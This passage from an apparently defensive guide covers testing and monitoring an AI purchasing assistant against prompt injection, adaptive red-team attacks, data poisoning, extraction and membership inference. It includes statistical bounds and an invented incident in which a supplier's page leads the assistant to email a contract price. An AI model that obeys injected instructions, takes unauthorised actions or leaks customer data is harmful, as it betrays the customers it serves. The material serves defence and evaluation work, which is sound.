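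There is also a case for measuring how often a model obeys injected instructions, even harmless ones. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave their attackers harmless goals, such as recording a blood pressure reading while the agent booked a tutor. A model may refuse to steal files because it recognises theft, yet still follow other instructions from untrusted sources, and an attacker may be able to combine harmless steps into a harmful result. If the example assistant often obeys but no data leaves, the company knows that its safety depends on the controls outside the model.

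### Checking that the test works

In the benchmark that Shaw audited, 39 of 43 attacks never reached the agent, but the software counted them as attack trials anyway. One model's reported attack success rate fell from 62.8% to zero after Shaw corrected the errors. This is one author's audit of one benchmark, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. They are easy to check for, though:

- Confirm from the log that the attack text was in the model's input.
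- Run the attack with the defence switched off. If it still never succeeds, the test says nothing about the defence.
- Run the task without an attack. A smaller model that Aljumaily and colleagues tested took unauthorised actions in 40% of its attack-free runs when it had no defence.
- Have people check a sample of the automatic verdicts. Nasr and colleagues warn that a model used as a grader can itself be fooled.

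### Fixed and adaptive attacks

As the tests of published defences showed earlier, a fixed set of known attacks overstates safety, because developers can tune a defence to it.

Most adaptive testing repeats a loop of writing an attack, running it, scoring the result and using the score to write a better one. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that is cheap to run. In each of six rounds, a language model reads a ranked list of earlier attacks, suggests why they failed and writes a new one. Its only feedback on them is how often each one worked. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, the PIGuard filter had stopped every fixed attack, but 28% of the adapted attacks succeeded.

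Testers should develop attacks on one set of tasks and score the final versions on another, or they may only measure how well an attack fits a few examples. CAISI did this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The best existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new one succeeded 81% of the time on unseen tasks.

The result also depends on how capable the attacker is. Kurakin and colleagues ran sixteen attacking agents that shared notes and had up to 320 attempts in total per scenario. Gemini 4 Argon, with its outside safeguards switched off, resisted all 100 scenarios for 150 attempts when the agents ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the agents ran on Argon itself, the target model resisted 87 scenarios for 150 attempts and 66 for all 320.

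People find attacks that software misses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times and hijacked every model at least once. An attack counted only if it was also concealed, which makes the results relevant to the pump maker's case because a customer who notices the theft can react. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. The example company can therefore start with attacks that others developed against robust models.

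A test also has to allow enough attempts. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public challenge to attack an email assistant, successful teams needed an average of 89 submissions to get past a text classifier and 506 to get past a language model acting as judge. Testers who stopped after 50 attempts could easily have rated both defences as safe. The numbers varied widely between teams, and they exclude teams that never succeeded.

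The company can run its fixed set of tests after every change, to check that old weaknesses remain closed, and run an adaptive search before each release. It should hire human testers before it switches on email. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a similar routine, in which Google catalogues new attacks, generates variants and runs its applications with and without each defence.

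### What agent benchmarks measure and omit

Public benchmarks save the company from inventing every attack, but each covers only part of what the company needs to know. The table draws on descriptions by Ma and colleagues, by Shaw and in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), and on the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026).

| Benchmark | What it measures | Main gap for the example service |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Harmful actions and theft of private data | Prepared inputs instead of whole tasks; no measure of usefulness |
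| AgentDojo | Attacks that succeed; user tasks completed with and without an attack | Fixed attacks |
| WASP | Attacks on web agents, with partial progress separate from the attacker's final goal | Fixed attacks |
| AutoDojo | Attacks that adapt to the defence; tasks completed | A small search budget |
| INFUSE | Attacks during 40 software and system tasks, including text that appears only while a program runs | No purchasing research |

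All five test injection, so a good score does not show whether a competitor can copy the assistant or detect a quotation in its index.

Tests should also measure usefulness, because a service that refuses every request would still get a perfect security score. In the AutoDojo tests, the filters PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the completion rate for ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half, even with no attack present. Shaw found that when a second model judged each action on GPT-5.6 Terra, it wrongly rejected 11.5% of harmless tasks and stopped no additional attacks.

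Measurements of lost usefulness can also be wrong. In the benchmark Shaw audited, even an agent with no defence appeared to raise false alarms, because the software counted missing files as rejections. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information the task needs. If the injection replaces the bill the user wants to pay, the agent cannot complete the task, whatever defence it has.

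The test questions should be as vague as customers' real ones. Adapted attacks against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 17% of the time when the user fully specified the action, and 54% when the user let the content determine it, as in "do everything on my to-do list". A test set of precise questions about delivery times would miss this weakness.

### What zero successes in 300 trials allows

Suppose the company runs 300 independent trials and no attack succeeds. The true success rate *p* could still be above zero. The usual upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which a run of *n* failures would have only a 5% chance:

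(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For *n* = 300 this gives 1.0%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same answer. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the two-sided version, the Clopper-Pearson interval, whose upper limit here is 1.2%.

If each attack attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, as calculated earlier. The last column of this table uses the general formula for *m* attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

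| Independent trials without a success | Highest rate per attempt | Highest chance of a success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 1,850 | 0.16% | 15% |
| 5,850 | 0.05% | 5% |

The company's ranking assumed that 15% of hostile suppliers would leak a document. If each supplier makes 100 attempts, the company needs about 1,850 trials without a leak to support that guess. With only 300, the upper limit on that share is 63%, which would mean up to 2,000 × 0.001 × 0.63 = 1.26 leaks a year instead of 0.3. The true figure may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that.

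*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported attack success rate of "0%", without the number of trials or the rounding rule, doesn't establish that no attack succeeded. Some developers also count challenges of up to 30 attempts each, which readers can't treat as independent trials.

### Why attempts are seldom independent

The formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. Both assumptions usually fail.

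If the 300 trials consist of ten wordings repeated thirty times each, and every repeat of a wording gives the same result, the company has effectively run only ten trials. Zero successes in ten trials is consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%.

Success rates also differ between scenarios. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks, gives each query its own rate. If *pᵢ* is the rate for scenario *i*, the chance of a success within *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ over the scenarios. Applying the simple formula to the average rate gives a higher figure, sometimes much higher. In the Qwen2.5-7B test, the 8% average came from attacks that succeeded every time on one of thirteen tasks and never on the other twelve. Ten attempts on each task would still succeed on only one task in thirteen, but the simple formula predicts 55%. In CAISI's test, 25 attempts raised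 the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Success would have been almost certain if every attempt had had the same, independent chance.

This is not very reassuring if the attacker can choose the target, because a supplier who finds the one task that always fails will use it and succeed every time.

Attackers also learn, so their later attempts are better. Argon's attackers broke 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 attempts and 34 within 320. If their chance of success per attempt had stayed constant, they would have broken about 26 by then. With so few scenarios, part of the gap could be luck.

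The company should use many different wordings and tasks, with few repeats, to estimate how widely a defence works. It should also choose a few valuable targets and let testers attack each one hundreds of times to estimate what a persistent supplier could do.

### Tests for the remaining threats

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Threat | Test | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
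| Data poisoning | Crawl false pages from test sites into a staging index, then ask 200 questions with known answers | The assistant states the falsehood as fact |
| Membership inference | Train the small model on a random half of 2,000 invented tickets, then try to identify that half | The tester finds clearly more than 1% of members at a 1% false positive rate |
| Inversion | Give a tester the embeddings of invented contracts | The tester recovers a name or price |
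| Data extraction | Put a different marker string in each store, then try to extract them | A marker reaches someone with no right to it |
| Model extraction | Give a tester five accounts and €5,000 to train a copy | The copy matches the assistant on 90% of new questions |
| Resource exhaustion | Ask 100 ordinary questions with and without planted puzzles and long task lists | Any question uses more than 50,000 tokens |

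To test for poisoning, testers should plant one, two and four poisoned passages per question and record separately whether the retriever returned them and whether the model used them in its answer. The service needs better source rules if the retriever often returns the passages, and voting or a clearer warning if the model often relies on them. Testers should also plant a false note in the service's memory during one session and check for its effect twenty sessions later.

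The membership test needs a random split between members and non-members. If the members were last year's tickets and the non-members this year's, a tester could tell them apart by date without learning anything about the model. The index needs its own version of the test, in which testers put half of a set of invented quotations in one customer's index and ask about all of them from another customer's account. If the access checks are sound, the testers should do no better than guessing which quotations are in the index.

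A marker string is a random code that appears nowhere else, such as an invented contract number. If each store has its own marker, the company can tell where a leak came from. One marker goes in the system prompt, one in each test customer's documents, one in memory and several in the invented tickets. Some of the ticket markers are repeated to show how repetition affects memorisation. The company then searches answers, emails and requested web addresses for the markers. Each store should also contain a marker fact, such as an invented pump at an unusual price, to catch leaks that have been translated or paraphrased.

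In the copying test, testers should also check whether anyone noticed the copying. They can compare the copy with the same small model before training, since that model already had some of the copy's ability. The company may need its main supplier's permission before running the test.

In the cost test, the most expensive question matters more than the average cost. If one question in 200 costs thirty times the normal amount, the average rises by only 14.5%.

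### Signals to watch

Tests cover the attacks that testers thought of, and monitoring can reveal others. David C advises operators to learn what normal use looks like and to log enough to spot departures from it, possibly including the model's full input and output. These logs need the short retention periods described earlier.

| Signal | Possible attack | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tool calls after reading the same page | An injection that the attacker is still refining | A broken link |
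| Email or web requests to unusual destinations | Data theft | A new supplier |
| One publisher's share of citations rises quickly | Index poisoning | A product launch |
| Similar questions from several accounts at coordinated times | Model copying or membership tests | Branches of one firm sharing a template |
| Higher cost per task | Planted puzzles, tool loops or a stolen key | An annual tender |

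The company should group failed tool calls by page as well as by account. If an instruction on a pump maker's page causes one failed call for each of four customers, each account shows only a single failure, but grouping by page shows all four together.

Alert thresholds have to allow for the number of sources the company watches. Suppose each of 2,000 suppliers' pages causes an average of one failed call every ten days, at random. An alert triggered by three failures from the same page in one day would go off by chance about twice a week. With a threshold of four, it would go off about once every four months. Real failures come in clusters when a website breaks, so the company should set the final threshold from its own logs.

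Marker strings avoid most of this problem. If the company keeps an invented contract in a test customer's index on the live service and the contract's number appears in another customer's answer, there is almost no innocent explanation. Other attacks leave hardly any trace. For example, a membership test with five ordinary questions and a single false delivery time would probably trigger none of these alerts.

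### Responding to one incident

The details of this incident are invented. At 10:05 on a Tuesday, an alert reports that the service has blocked four emails to the same unknown address. In each case, the assistant had just read the same pump maker's page. The log shows a fifth email, at 9:40, which contained a customer's contract price and which the customer had approved.

1. **Cut actions.** The engineer on duty switches off email for all customers and stops retrieval of the pump maker's pages. This is broader than necessary, but nobody knows yet whether other pages contain the instruction. Customers can still ask questions. According to Gavish, Google also uses configuration changes for immediate threats, because they are faster than retraining a model. The engineer saves the page and the logs as evidence.
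2. **Revoke credentials.** The company ends every session that read the page and replaces the email tool's key, along with any other key those sessions could use. If somebody is already using a stolen key, this step has to happen at the same time as the first.
3. **Roll back the index and memory.** Staff use the provenance records to delete the publisher's passages and everything the assistant derived from them. They also search other sites for the same wording.
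4. **Notify.** The company tells the affected customer which price leaked, when and to what address, and contacts the other four. The first customer may be negotiating with the pump maker that week, so a phone call is better than a monthly report.

Notification comes last in the order of work, but it shouldn't wait for the clean-up to finish. If the email also contained personal data, such as a buyer's name, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally requires the company to tell the authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

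The approved email needs more investigation than the four blocked ones, because it got through a working control. Staff should check what the approval screen showed the customer. They then add the page and several reworded versions of it to the fixed test set, and switch email back on once the repaired service blocks them all. Rehearsing the four steps on the staging copy would show whether the engineer on duty can switch off email at night.

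### When to rank the threats again

A change to the service can make the old ranking wrong even if every test still passes.

| Change | What to estimate again |
|---|---|
| A new tool, such as one that places orders | Loss from a successful injection |
| A new data source, such as customers' email | Number of possible attackers; loss from a leak |
| A new or updated model | Obedience, memorisation and cost per question |
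| A new group of customers | Attackers' motives; legal duties |
| An incident or a surprising test result | The estimate it contradicts |

The company can write down in advance which results would change its plans. For example, prompt injection would drop below poisoning in the original ranking if expected leaks fell below 0.15 a year.

A new model can change the results a great deal. Against the same attacker and within 150 attempts, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted attack in 3 of 100 scenarios, Gemini 3.7 Flash in 31 and Gemini 4 Argon in 87. CAISI found in the competition that more capable models were not uniformly more robust, so the company can't assume that an upgrade is safer. Saxton also reruns the tests of the home system's tool rules after any change to its settings, even a small one, because more than one file can define those rules.

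Attackers can also improve while the service stays the same. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 73 scenarios when the attacking agents ran on the same model, but only 34 when they ran on Argon. The company should therefore re-rank the threats and repeat its adaptive tests with a current attacking model at least twice a year.
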